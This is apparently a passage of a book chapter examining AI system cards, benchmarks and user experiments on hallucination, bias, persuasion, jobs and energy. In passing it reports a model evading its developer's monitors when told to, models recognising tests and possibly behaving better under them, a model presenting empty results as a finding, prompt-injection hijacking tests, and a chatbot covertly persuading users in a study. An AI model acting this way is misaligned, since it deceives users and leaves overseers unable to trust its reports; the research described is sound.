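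The chapter on health shows how informative a card can be. HealthBench Professional grades answers to clinicians' questions, and longer answers have more chances to earn points, so OpenAI subtracts 1.47 points for every 500 characters beyond 2,000. GPT-6 Astra's answers averaged 3,185 characters and scored 68.2 before the adjustment. The penalty of 1.47 × 1,185/500, or about 3.5 points, gives the published score of 64.7. Readers can check this arithmetic but not the grading, and a score for answers is weak evidence of what patients do with them, as Bean's experiment showed.

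Other developers cover a different mix of topics. Anthropic's card for Claude Fable 5.2 has sections on honesty and "malicious influence campaigns", both of which appear in Mowshowitz's *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026). It also has a section on "self-serving bias", which concerns a model favouring itself. Brown and colleagues measured a different kind of bias, prejudice against groups of people. Anthropic has not dropped that subject, and its 2025 cards included scores on a standard test of whether a model falls back on stereotypes when a question doesn't contain enough information to answer it.

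Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) devotes far more space to persuasion than OpenAI does. Its section on "harmful manipulation" runs to about 15 pages, compared with about 12 on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and seven on cyberattacks. The *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) from xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, also assesses harmful manipulation. xAI organises its safety tests around malicious use and loss of control, and separately assesses abilities that people could use for good or harm. None of these categories covers people losing work to a model that functions as intended, such as a translator whose clients switch to it.

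Developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download, sometimes disclose information that developers of closed models do not. In the model card for Llama 3.1, Meta (2024) reported that training took 39.3 million hours of chip time and estimated the resulting emissions at 11,390 tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent. The card contains little about false statements and bias beyond a warning that the model may give "inaccurate, biased or other objectionable responses". Meta may have found the training figures easier to publish because anyone who downloaded the model would learn its size anyway.

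The table compares OpenAI's documents over seven years and includes Meta's card for contrast. "No result" means that a document either does not mention the topic or mentions it only in passing, without data.

| Document | False statements | Bias | Persuasion | Jobs | Environment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 report and model card, 2019 | A sentence | Small exploratory tests | Measured indirectly, by credibility | No result | No result |
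| GPT-3 paper, 2020 | Trivia scores only | Measured | Measured indirectly, by whether readers spot machine text | No result | Measured |
| GPT-4 system card, 2023 | Measured | Examples, no rates | Testers' judgement | A short discussion, no data | No result |
| Llama 3.1 model card, 2024 | A sentence | A sentence | No result | No result | Measured |
| GPT-6 Astra system card, 2026 | Measured, on hard cases | No heading in chapters 1–9 | No heading in chapters 1–9 | No heading in chapters 1–9 | No heading in chapters 1–9 |

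None of these documents includes a measured result on jobs. OpenAI published measured results on bias and energy in 2020, when it was much smaller and had far fewer users. It continued to measure bias for some years, and its GPT-5 card of August 2025 still included a score on the stereotype test that Anthropic used. The absence of a bias heading in 2026 is therefore a fairly recent change.

### Why severe risks came to the front

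The simplest explanation is that the models became better at dangerous work. OpenAI rates GPT-6 Astra "Critical" for cybersecurity. With the right tools, the model can find unknown flaws in well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. GPT-2 raised no such concern. A developer that devoted such a model's card to gender stereotypes would have its priorities wrong.

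The companies' own rules also pushed the cards in this direction. In December 2023 OpenAI first published its Preparedness Framework, a policy for testing models for catastrophic risks and deciding how to respond. Other developers wrote similar policies, and 16 companies promised to do so at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. Laws in the EU and California have since reinforced the practice. Under the current version of OpenAI's framework, a model rated "High" needs safeguards before release, and one rated "Critical" also needs them during development. When OpenAI realised that GPT-6 Astra might be Critical, it encrypted saved copies of the model and paused internal work that didn't meet the new safeguards.

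A test of cyberattacks can therefore delay a product, and the company must record how it decided. The framework has no comparable rule for tests of bias, so it doesn't require OpenAI to act if a model's answers favour male surgeons. Findings that trigger decisions tend to get chapters, while others appear only if someone on the staff cares enough to include them.

Severe risks are also easier to test before release. A tester can give a model a vulnerable program and learn within a week whether it broke in. No equivalent test exists for unemployment, because the result depends on what thousands of employers do over several years. This is a good reason to leave an employment forecast out of a system card, but a much weaker one to leave out bias, which researchers measured in 2020 with a list of occupations, or energy use, which the developer can measure with a meter.

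Developers may also have a commercial motive. Telling customers that a model can find flaws in well-protected systems shows them that it is very good at programming, while telling them that it stereotypes job applicants only gives them a reason to hesitate. The incentive exists, but none of the documents shows that developers think this way.

The shift has exceptions. OpenAI now measures some social harms that its researchers barely considered in 2020, especially harms to people who grow attached to a chatbot. It tested GPT-6 Astra in long simulated conversations about mental health, self-harm and emotional reliance, and it has separate tests for users under 18. These harms have an individual victim, and a reviewer can often recognise a bad answer by reading the conversation. Harms that show up only across a population, such as slow changes in political opinion or wages, have been measured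 less.

### OpenAI stops tracking persuasion

Persuasion used to be one of the four risks in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, alongside cybersecurity, model autonomy, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. OpenAI rated each risk low, medium, high or critical, and could release a model only if every rating was medium or below after safeguards, so a high rating for persuasion alone could in principle have prevented a release.

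For the GPT-4o system card of August 2024, OpenAI compared political articles written by the model with ones by professional writers. The model's articles were no more persuasive overall, but they were more persuasive in three of 12 comparisons, and OpenAI rated the risk as just inside medium. It also tested the model's voice on more than 3,800 people in US states without close Senate races. The model's audio clips moved opinions 78% as much as human recordings, and its conversations moved them 65% as much as human ones.

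On April 15, 2025, OpenAI published a new version of the framework that no longer included persuasion. The tracked categories became biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement, and they were still the same in November 2026, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026). OpenAI now tracks a risk only if it is plausible, measurable, severe and "net new" (beyond what was possible before), and if its harm would be immediate or impossible to remedy. "Severe" means the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

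OpenAI's stated reason was that persuasion did not meet these criteria. It argued that many of the problems need society-wide solutions, such as labels that record where an image came from. It said it would itself restrict the use of its products for political campaigning and lobbying, set rules for its models' behaviour, and investigate influence operations by its users.

*Fortune* published some critical replies the next day. Oren Etzioni, a computer scientist who had founded a non-profit to detect deepfakes, called the decision a mistake given how persuasive the models were becoming, and wondered whether OpenAI was putting revenue first. Courtney Radsch, a researcher on AI ethics, said the decision ignored context, because persuasion can be far more dangerous for children, people who know little about AI and people in authoritarian states.

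OpenAI's argument is coherent if one accepts its criteria. Nobody has shown that a chatbot's persuasion could kill thousands of people, and no OpenAI model had scored above medium, so the old rule had never blocked a release. But OpenAI chose the criteria itself, and they exclude almost any effect that builds up slowly. A model that shifted a country's opinions by a percentage point a year would cause no immediate harm, and someone could always argue that there was still time to correct it. Radsch's objection is harder to answer than Etzioni's, because a threshold based on mass casualties can't account for harm concentrated among people who are easy to mislead.

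The practical loss was the comparison with human writers, which OpenAI could still have published for each new model after dropping persuasion as grounds for blocking a release. Banning political campaigns and closing propagandists' accounts help prevent misuse, but they don't measure how persuasive the model has become in ordinary conversation.

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* lists harmful manipulation as a misuse risk beside weapons and cyberattacks. The company set a threshold for models that someone could misuse to change beliefs and behaviour systematically, in ways that might lead to severe harm. Google DeepMind (2026) called that threshold exploratory when it published new research on manipulation in March. Its earlier *Gemini 3 Pro FSF Report* had described research on the severe risks of manipulation as "nascent". Two leading developers thus agreed that the science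 was immature, but Google DeepMind responded by testing more while the other stopped tracking the risk.

Regulation may account for part of the difference. The EU's code of practice for developers of general-purpose models lists harmful manipulation as one of four systemic risks to assess. Google signed the code, and xAI signed its safety chapter. But OpenAI also signed the code, so it may be assessing manipulation and reporting the results only to regulators.

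### What developers publish elsewhere

Developers may publish elsewhere on subjects that their system cards omit. Since February 2025, Anthropic has released the Anthropic Economic Index, a series of reports that uses records of conversations to study how people work with Claude. OpenAI has published research on how people use ChatGPT, and both companies issue reports on misuse by scammers, hackers and propagandists. Much of this is more informative about society than anything in the cards, because it comes from use after release.

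In October 2025, OpenAI also separately published a test of political bias with about 500 questions. It estimated from a sample of real traffic that fewer than 0.01% of ChatGPT's answers showed signs of political bias. ChatGPT was receiving about 2.5 billion messages a day at the time, so the upper limit is about 250,000 such answers a day. Whether that matters depends on who got the answers and what they asked, which the percentage doesn't show.

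Energy figures are even more scattered. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, gave a figure for the average ChatGPT query on his personal blog in June 2025. The French developer Mistral published an environmental study of one of its models in July, and Google published a paper on Gemini in August. Mistral included training, Google counted only the energy used to run the model, and Altman didn't explain what he had counted. A reader comparing the three figures would therefore learn very little about which company's model used less energy.

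OpenAI publishes its safety test results in several places. Its *Deployment safety* page lists new cards, addenda to old cards and updates to addenda. GPT-6.1 Terra, for example, is covered by an addendum to the card for GPT-6 Astra. The company also started a Safety Evaluations Hub to report scores such as hallucination rates between releases, as described in Tom's Guide's *OpenAI just published a new safety report on AI development*. This improves on a document fixed at launch, but researchers now have to find out which page has the latest figure.

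Developers also change these documents after publishing them. Between September 3 and September 29, 2026, OpenAI made six entries in the change log of the GPT-6 Astra card. In one, it corrected the model's health scores because the original test had been set up wrongly. In another, it removed a chart comparing metrics, to reduce confusion. OpenAI deserves credit for logging such changes, but anyone who quoted the card in its first two weeks may have repeated a wrong score.

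One developer's reports are also hard to compare from year to year. In 2023 OpenAI reported its progress on hallucinations as an improvement over GPT-3.5. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card*, from October 2025, used SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions chosen to be difficult. The August version of GPT-5 answered 49% of them wrongly and the October version 52%. The original *GPT-5 System Card* had claimed "significant advances in reducing hallucinations". Both statements can be true, since older models also did badly on SimpleQA and few users ask such obscure questions. By 2026 OpenAI's main test used conversations that users had flagged. These three measures do not show a trend, and OpenAI warns readers not to compare most scores across cards.

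There are decent reasons for changing a test. OpenAI has retired some tests because they no longer separated good models from bad ones once every model scored 99%. It could still run the old test alongside the new one for a year, as statistical agencies often do when they revise a price index, so that readers could at least link the two series.

### How much weight to give a developer's word

A developer's statements deserve the most weight when they go against its interests. OpenAI disclosed that GPT-6 Astra was harder to monitor than its predecessor and could sometimes evade the company's own monitors when testers told it to. It also reported that GPT-6.2 had initially become less resistant in places to jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around its safeguards, before the company made adjustments. Mowshowitz, who is often scathing about OpenAI, praised it for admitting that GPT-6.2 Astra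 had reached the "High" level for AI self-improvement. A company has little reason to invent such findings. It has more reason to claim that a model is safer than the last one, and that claim is especially open to doubt when the company picked the tests.

Outside testers add some independence. Gray Swan, a company that specialises in attacking AI systems, tried to hijack GPT-6 Astra with instructions hidden in web pages and other material. It succeeded an estimated 8.5% of the time within 15 attempts per scenario, compared with 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The result is more credible because Gray Swan has its own reputation to protect. Still, OpenAI arranged the testing and published the figures in its own card, so an outsider can't tell whether a less flattering result would have appeared as prominently.

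Omissions are the hardest part of a card to interpret. If a card has no section on bias, the developer may not have tested for it, or may have left the results out or published them elsewhere. OpenAI explained why it stopped tracking persuasion, so people could argue with its reasons, but it has not explained most of the other gaps. Some omissions also prevent outsiders from making their own assessments. *Behold Mythos!*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, lists the size, architecture, training data and training methods of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 as undisclosed. Without these details, outsiders can only roughly guess how much energy training used.

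Developers write a model card before the public has used the model, so even a completely candid card can't describe how the model affected the people who used it. It can only report how the model behaved in tests, and models increasingly recognise when they are being tested. GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of this than GPT-6 Astra had. If a model behaves better when it suspects a test, even an honest developer's card will be too optimistic, and the developer may be unable to tell by how much.

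## Tests of the models themselves

Developers decide what goes into a system card, but anyone with access to a model can test it. Most such tests are benchmarks, which consist of a set of items, a rule for scoring the answers, and an overall score. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns et al., 2025) gives the example of GSM8K, a set of school mathematics word problems. A model's score is the percentage of problems for which its final answer exactly matches the answer key. Researchers then treat the score as a measure of a broader ability, in this case multi-step reasoning.

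Exact matching is popular because a computer can apply it cheaply to thousands of answers. Of the 445 benchmarks that Bean and colleagues reviewed, 81% used it at least in part. One drawback is that "I don't know" scores zero, the same as a wrong answer.

### Why models state falsehoods

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 when Adam Kalai's birthday was and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts, it gave three different dates, all wrong. The researchers trace such hallucinations to both stages of training.

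In pre-training, the problem is statistical. Suppose someone has to sort a mixture of statements, half of them true and half false but plausible. A language model can do this job if we count a statement as true whenever the model gives it a probability above a certain threshold. A model that sorts badly must be giving a good deal of probability to false statements, so it will also write them. Kalai and colleagues proved that

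error rate ≥ 2 × (sorting error) − v/f − δ

Here v is the number of acceptable replies to a question, f is the number of plausible false ones, and δ measures how badly the model's probabilities match the frequencies in its training text. A question about a birthday has two acceptable replies (the right date and "I don't know") and 364 false ones, so v/f is about 0.005. Pre-training pushes δ towards zero. A model that misclassifies 10% of statements about birthdays will therefore give a false birthday at least about 19% of the time.

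Birthdays are a hard case because they follow no pattern. For facts of this kind, a model's error rate after pre-training should be at least the share of facts that appear exactly once in the training text. If 20% of birthdays appear only once, the model should get at least 20% wrong. This is because a text full of facts that appear only once probably omits many similar facts, just as a birdwatcher who has seen many species only once can expect that there are many others they haven't seen.

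These results apply to a model before post-training, which could in principle teach it to decline to answer. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) cites a stronger 2024 proof by Xu and colleagues that every language model hallucinates on some input. Kalai and colleagues reply that a program could answer a fixed list of questions from a database, say "I don't know" to everything else, and never hallucinate. Xu's proof counts any mismatch with the correct answer as a hallucination, so the two claims seem compatible, since a model can avoid falsehoods by declining to answer even though it can't be right about everything.

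Models still guess after post-training, and Kalai and colleagues attribute this to how benchmarks are scored. They examined ten influential benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". On such a test, a model with a 10% chance of being right gains a tenth of a point on average by guessing and nothing by declining. A developer that tunes its models for these scores will end up with models that guess when uncertain. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) points out that human feedback can have the same effect, because the people who rate answers often prefer confident ones.

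Kalai and colleagues propose stating a confidence threshold t in a benchmark's instructions and deducting t/(1 − t) points for each mistake. If a model has a probability p of being right, answering earns p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t) points on average, which is positive only when p is greater than t. At t = 0.9, the deduction is nine points. A model with an 80% chance of being right would lose a point on average by answering, while one with a 95% chance would gain half a point.

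The four researchers, three of whom worked at OpenAI, place much of the responsibility on public leaderboards. This is a little convenient for OpenAI, because a developer can penalise wrong guesses in its own training however leaderboards score them.

At least one prominent benchmark already penalises guessing. AA-Omniscience, from the independent testing company Artificial Analysis, has 6,000 hard questions in fields including law, health and software. It adds a point for a right answer, deducts one for a wrong answer and leaves the score unchanged when the model declines to answer. When Artificial Analysis (2025) introduced it in November 2025, even the best models scored slightly above zero, meaning they gave barely more right answers than wrong ones.

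The same benchmark yields a "hallucination rate", the share of wrong answers among the questions that the model did not get right. If a model gets 60 questions out of 100 right, answers 10 wrongly and declines 30, its hallucination rate is 25%, although only 10% of its replies are false. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), a yearly survey of the field, gives rates from 22% to 94% for 26 leading models. According to Artificial Analysis' *All evaluations*, by late 2026 the lowest rate had fallen to 4%, for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, and the highest accuracy was 79%, for Claude Fable 5.2. Artificial Analysis has revised the test since the Stanford report, so the comparison is rough, but the improvement is too large for the revision to explain.

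A model can have a low hallucination rate without knowing much. The third-lowest rate, 8%, belonged to LFM3-1.7B, which is about the size of GPT-2 and presumably declines to answer most of the questions. Rates also depend heavily on the task. When models only had to summarise a news article they were given, the 15 best performers in the AI Index added false information to between 1.8% and 5.4% of their summaries.

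### Bias in ambiguous questions and in hiring

Bias is harder to score than factual errors, because someone first has to decide what an unbiased answer would be. Anthropic's and OpenAI's 2025 cards test for stereotypes with the Bias Benchmark for QA (BBQ), which Parrish, Chen and colleagues published in 2021. BBQ avoids the problem by asking questions that can't be answered from the information given. A typical item might say that a 25-year-old and a 60-year-old applied for a job, and then ask which of them was bad with computers. The options are the younger applicant, the older one and "can't be determined", and only the last is correct.

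Each item also has a version with an extra sentence that settles the answer, sometimes against the stereotype. Without this version, a model could get a perfect score by never picking anyone. The bias score is how often the model wrongly picks a person multiplied by how far its picks lean towards the stereotype. Suppose a model names someone in 100 of 1,000 ambiguous questions, and 70 of those answers fit the stereotype. Its lean is 2 × 0.7 − 1, or 0.4, on a scale from −1 to 1. Multiplying this by the 10% error rate gives a bias score of 0.04.

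According to OpenAI's GPT-5 system card, the reasoning version of GPT-5 did about as well as its predecessor o3 on the ambiguous questions, but slightly worse when the text contained the answer. A developer that tested only the ambiguous questions would have missed this difference.

BBQ lets a model answer "can't be determined", but an employer with a job to fill has to choose someone. *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (Karvonen and Marks, 2025) had models decide whether to interview applicants, and varied the names on the CVs to suggest different races and genders. Earlier studies had found that a simple instruction not to discriminate could remove bias. When Karvonen and Marks added realistic details, such as a description of the company's culture and a rule to accept only the top 10% of candidates, the instruction stopped working and interview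 rates differed by up to 12 percentage points between groups.

The gaps consistently favoured Black candidates over white ones and women over men. Many people would expect the opposite from GPT-3's lean towards male words in 2020. A bias score from one situation is therefore a poor guide to another, which is a reason to audit the task itself. As Stanford HAI points out, a fairness measure that suits a hiring tool may not suit a diagnostic one. The models in this audit, which included GPT-4o and Claude 4 Sonnet, are now old, and newer ones could favour either group or neither.

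### Languages and dialects

A model can also treat people unequally by working less well in their language. One Slovenian benchmark tests common sense by describing a situation and asking which of two options is its likelier cause or effect. It has a version in standard Slovenian and another in the dialect of Cerkno, a town in the west of the country. The AI Index gives these results:

| Model | Standard Slovenian | Cerkno dialect |
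|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 99.8% | 88.6% |
| Mistral Medium 3.1 | 90.0% | 53.2% |
| Llama 3.3 | 87.0% | 53.6% |

The AI Index describes several models as losing close to half their accuracy, which if anything understates the problem. Guessing between two options gives 50%, so Mistral Medium 3.1 and Llama 3.3 kept less than a tenth of their advantage over guessing. GPT-5 kept more than three quarters of its advantage, so stronger models may close much of the gap, though speakers of small dialects would still be among the last to benefit.

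The evidence on larger languages is more mixed. On HELM Arabic, a set of seven Arabic benchmarks, a regional model called LLM-X averaged 0.86, ahead of Gemini 2.5 Flash at 0.82 and GPT-5.1 at 0.81. But Arabic.ai, the company behind LLM-X, also helped develop HELM Arabic, so the model's small lead isn't very persuasive. In a ranking for Indian languages based on users' votes on answers, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.1 came first.

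### High scores and unreliable work

Even in English, a model with excellent test scores can do office work poorly. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announcement reports that the model scored 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a benchmark of very difficult mathematics, and 100% on ExploitBench, a test of hacking. Epoch AI, the research group that created FrontierMath, then tested six models, including this one, on 11 tasks from its own office work, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*).

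*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that Epoch graded the models' work with the checklists it uses for its employees. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 tied for first, each meeting 65% of the requirements on average. In one experiment, GPT-6 Astra gave the models it was studying too little room to answer, so 22% of the runs returned nothing. It then presented these empty responses as a key finding about the models' abilities. Fable 5.1 drew a chart too cluttered to read easily, despite having many examples of Epoch's style.

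Hong and colleagues warn against reading 65% as two thirds of the way to automation, because the models may have met the easier requirements and a manager would have sent back every task. Strong models can fail so consistently partly because small chances of error compound across requirements. If a job has 20 requirements and a model has a 95% chance of meeting each, independently of the others, it will meet all 20 only 36% of the time.

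Newer models did not change this result. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported in November that none of six models met Epoch's employee standard on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, 17 points less than Claude Fable 5.2. Yet *The Epoch Brief* (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026) notes that the two roughly tie on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale, and that Fable 5.2 had just set a record of 174 on it. An employer who looked only at the index would have seen no reason to prefer either model. On research tasks, the models tended to reuse existing ideas and settle for their first attempt, and they preferred their own output to better work by people. Two Claude models did reach the level of a contractor at analysing a data centre.

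Epoch's study is small, and its staff were judging work that might one day replace their own. The results also understate the models' success in one respect. Before publishing the October results, Epoch removed a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 usually did it acceptably in one try, and Epoch now partly automates that step. If testers remove the tasks that models can do, the remaining tasks will always make the models look less capable than they are.

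The Remote Labor Index measures how many freelance projects, such as architectural drawings and animations, AI models can complete at least as well as a paid professional. Human judges compare each model's work with the professional's. When the benchmark launched, the best model matched or beat the professional on 2.5% of projects. Claude Fable 5 later reached 15.8%, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, but it still fell short on about five projects in six.

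The errors models make are also changing. The Decoder's *New benchmark exposes how badly AI struggles with real knowledge work* describes a test of 91 office tasks on which weaker models overlooked files or produced unusable results. Stronger models met the obvious requirements but missed details that a reader could catch only by combining several sources. Mollick (2026), in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, similarly finds that the gaps in Fable 5.2's abilities no longer consist of simple errors or hallucinations. This is progress, but mistakes that take an expert an hour to find may be more dangerous than obvious ones.

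### When a lead is too small to count

Benchmark tables invite readers to rank developers, often on differences of a point or two. Suppose that one model scores 90% and another 92%, each on its own 500 independent questions. The standard error of the difference is

√(0.90 × 0.10/500 + 0.92 × 0.08/500) ≈ 0.018

The 95% margin is 1.96 times the standard error, or about 3.5 percentage points. The second model's true lead could be anywhere from −1.5 to 5.5 points, so the test does not show which model is better. To bring the margin down to two points, each model would have to answer about 1,570 questions.

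When two models answer the same 500 questions, the margin of error on the difference between their scores depends on how often they disagree. A model that gets ten more questions right than the other leads by two points. If it alone is right on 12 questions and the other alone is right on two, the margin of error is about 1.5 points and the lead is probably real. If the counts are 30 and 20, the lead is the same but the margin of error is about 2.8 points. Readers can't tell these cases apart unless the developer publishes the results for each question, or at least the margin of error. Only 16% of the benchmarks that Bean and colleagues reviewed came with uncertainty estimates or statistical tests.

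### Does a benchmark measure what its name promises?

Adding questions to a test makes its score more precise, but it doesn't help if the questions measure the wrong thing. Researchers call a test valid for a concept, such as reasoning or safety, if its score is good evidence about that concept. Andrew Bean, who also led the medical advice experiment, and 28 other experts looked for signs of validity in benchmarks from six leading conferences up to 2024.

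About 78% of the papers defined what they were measuring, but nearly half of the definitions were contested. For example, people disagree about what counts as harm, so the definition of "harmlessness" is contested. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks, and only 53% of the papers offered any evidence that their test was valid. The reviewers' judgments were somewhat uncertain, because when two of them read the same paper, their agreement was only about halfway between chance and perfect.

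Some flaws in benchmarks are subtle. Many benchmarks borrow questions from AIME, an American mathematics competition that bans calculators. Its questions therefore use numbers that are easy to handle, and a high score doesn't show that a model can cope with awkward ones. One check is to compare scores across several tests. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) explains that scores on different mathematics benchmarks should be positively correlated, and more strongly with one another than with scores on tests of something else. If they aren't, at least some of the benchmarks are measuring something other than mathematics.

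A model may also have seen borrowed questions in training. About 43% of the benchmarks reused data from earlier ones. Suppose a model can answer 80% of new questions, but a fifth of the test was in its training text and it has memorised those answers. It will score 0.2 × 100 + 0.8 × 80, or 84%. The extra four points are more than the gap between many leading models. Writing new questions and keeping them secret solves this, but then outsiders can't check them for mistakes. Epoch's own reviews suggest such checks are needed. In October 2026 Epoch rated one benchmark as verified and three as flawed, and had too little information to judge four others.

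Models can also recognise a test without having seen its questions. *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham, Edkins and colleagues, 2025) tested models on a mixture of transcripts from tests and from real use. Given one transcript of each kind, Gemini 2.5 Pro would have picked out the test about 83% of the time, compared with 92% for people. Newer models, such as GPT-6.2 Astra, are probably better at this. Recognising a test doesn't help a model that lacks the answer, so scores for knowledge are fairly safe from this problem, but scores for honesty or bias are more doubtful.

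### Which results developers report

Despite these faults, shared benchmarks let readers compare developers, but developers use them far more for abilities than for social harms. The AI Index checked which results seven developers had reported for well-known models such as GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 and Claude Opus 4.5. Its table shows 36 of 63 possible results on nine capability benchmarks, but only five results on nine benchmarks for bias, safety and related subjects. Only Claude Opus 4.5 had results on more than two of the latter nine.

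Stanford HAI cautions that developers also run internal tests, but outsiders can't compare tests that each company designs for itself. Independent testers have not supplied the missing results, because they too concentrate on reasoning, programming and mathematics. This focus is partly practical, since a mathematics problem has the same answer everywhere, while what counts as fair depends on how a model is used. But that doesn't explain why most of the seven developers also did not report a result on SimpleQA, whose questions have definite answers.

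### From a score to an amount of harm

Even a full table of valid scores would not show how much harm the models do, because harm also depends on how often people use a model for a given purpose and how many of its errors they catch. Suppose people ask an old model a million legal questions. It gets 10% wrong and they catch 80% of the mistakes, which leaves 20,000 uncaught. A new model gets only 2% wrong, so people trust it more. They ask it five million questions and catch only 40% of the mistakes, which leaves 60,000 uncaught.

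The new model may still do more good than harm, because it also gave 4.9 million correct answers, some of them to people who could not have paid a lawyer. Uncaught errors also differ greatly in their consequences, but a benchmark counts each as one wrong answer. An invented court case is harmless in a pub quiz but serious in a court filing, and lawyers have submitted filings that cite invented cases.

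## Experiments on people who use the models

Benchmarks don't measure how a model's answers affect the people who read them. Researchers can study those effects by comparing people who use chatbots with people who don't, but the two groups usually differed before any of them used one. If heavy users are lonelier, the chatbot may have isolated them, or they may have started using it because they were already lonely.

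### Why chance should decide who gets the chatbot

Suppose that a chatbot has no effect on loneliness at all. On a scale from 1 to 4, the people who choose to use it average 2.6 and everyone else averages 2.2. A survey would find a gap of 0.4, all of which existed beforehand. In general,

gap between users and non-users = effect of the chatbot on users + gap that would have existed anyway

If a coin toss decides who gets the chatbot, lonely people end up in both groups about equally, so the second term is zero on average. Chance still leaves some difference between the groups, but it shrinks as the groups grow. The 95% confidence interval around a result shows roughly how far chance could have moved it.

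The comparison group matters as much as random assignment. In Bean's trial of medical advice, for example, every group had something to consult, so the trial can't show whether a chatbot is better than no help.

Researchers often report effects in standard deviations, which measure how widely scores are spread. An effect of 0.26 standard deviations moves someone from the middle of a group to about the 60th percentile.

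### Persuasion in paid conversations

In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), later published in *Science*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues ran three experiments with 76,977 participants, 19 models and 707 political issues. Extra training for persuasion made models up to 51% more persuasive, which would turn a 10-point shift in opinion into one of about 15 points. Better instructions made them up to 27% more persuasive. Tailoring arguments to the individual and using a larger model had smaller effects.

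The team also checked 466,769 of the models' factual claims. The methods that made models more persuasive did so by getting them to use more information, but also made them less accurate. One plausible reason is that a model that has to produce many supporting facts runs out of true ones.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with people who are good at persuasion. Participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a model or a person, and then rated their agreement again. A control group chatted with ChatGPT about something non-political. The table shows how far each kind of persuader moved opinion compared with the control group.

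| Persuader | Shift towards the proposal, in points |
|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI models | about 13 |

The researchers tried to give the debaters every advantage. The debaters, who included four world champions, chose the issues, had about eight hours of paid preparation and competed for a top prize of £1,000. In the coaching, they practised against the AI that had beaten them and saw what it would have written at any point in their earlier conversations.

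The AI's advantage came from volume. Its replies averaged 294 words and began in under a second, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers made the AI write at human length and speed, its factual claims fell from about 37 to 12 per conversation, and it only tied with the coached debaters.

Across persuaders, the total number of checkable claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate ones. When more of the claims were false, participants were barely more likely to feel that their partner had made things up. The loss of accuracy found in 2025 therefore does little to make a persuader less convincing, and readers can't be relied on to trust an inaccurate persuader less.

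Hackenburg and colleagues also measured behaviour by letting participants give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after a conversation. Compared with the control group, canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity increased donations by 6.6 pence per person, and Claude Opus 4.6 increased them by 21.3 pence. Most of the effects faded. When the team contacted participants again five to ten months after the policy conversations, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. The team also detected no effect on a new donation decision after about four and a half months.

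Opinions about candidates seem harder to move than opinions about policies. PsyPost's *AI can change political opinions by flooding voters* describes US trials in which a six-minute chat shifted support by nearly four points out of 100, which is still more than a campaign advertisement usually achieves. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) likewise reports that seven leading models outperformed standard campaign advertisements in experiments with 19,145 people. Anthropic's Claude models were the most persuasive.

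### Persuasion in ordinary use

All of these trials paid people to sit through an argument. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2026), in *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach*, call this "enforced exposure". Outside a study, someone using a chatbot to plan a holiday may never give it a chance to argue a position.

Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested what happens when people choose their own topics. They built a chatbot with web search and voice features and recruited registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota. After four weeks of getting used to it, 3,160 people entered one of three groups at random:

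- **Covert persuasion:** for eight weeks, the chatbot argued against the user's view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject came up naturally.
- **Open persuasion:** the chatbot behaved normally for eight weeks, and a second chatbot then openly argued against the user's view in a single conversation.
- **Control:** the chatbot behaved normally throughout.

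Covert persuasion moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, and the open conversation moved it by 0.36. In a vote on a $1,500 monthly payment, support would have shifted by 1 and 21 percentage points, respectively. The confidence interval for the 1-point shift runs from −1.6 to 3.7 points, so covert persuasion might not have changed the vote at all.

The chatbot had few chances to bring up basic income. It did so in about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the covert group never saw the subject mentioned. Exposure would have been even lower if the researchers had not added economic news and suggested topics to the site partway through.

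But low exposure explains only part of the tenfold gap. Assignment to the covert group raised the share of people who saw the chatbot's argument by 51 percentage points, so the argument's effect on those it reached was about 0.07 standard deviations (0.034/0.51), a fifth of the effect of the open conversation. The covert arguments were also shorter, with a median of 54 words on basic income per conversation, compared with 212 in the open one.

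Timing probably explains some of the remaining difference between the open and covert effects. The researchers measured the open conversation's effect immediately afterwards, while a covert remark might have been weeks old by the final survey. Among people whose chats had offered an opportunity for a covert remark in the previous 24 hours, the covert effect was 0.099 standard deviations. These people were not a random subset, so the figure is only suggestive.

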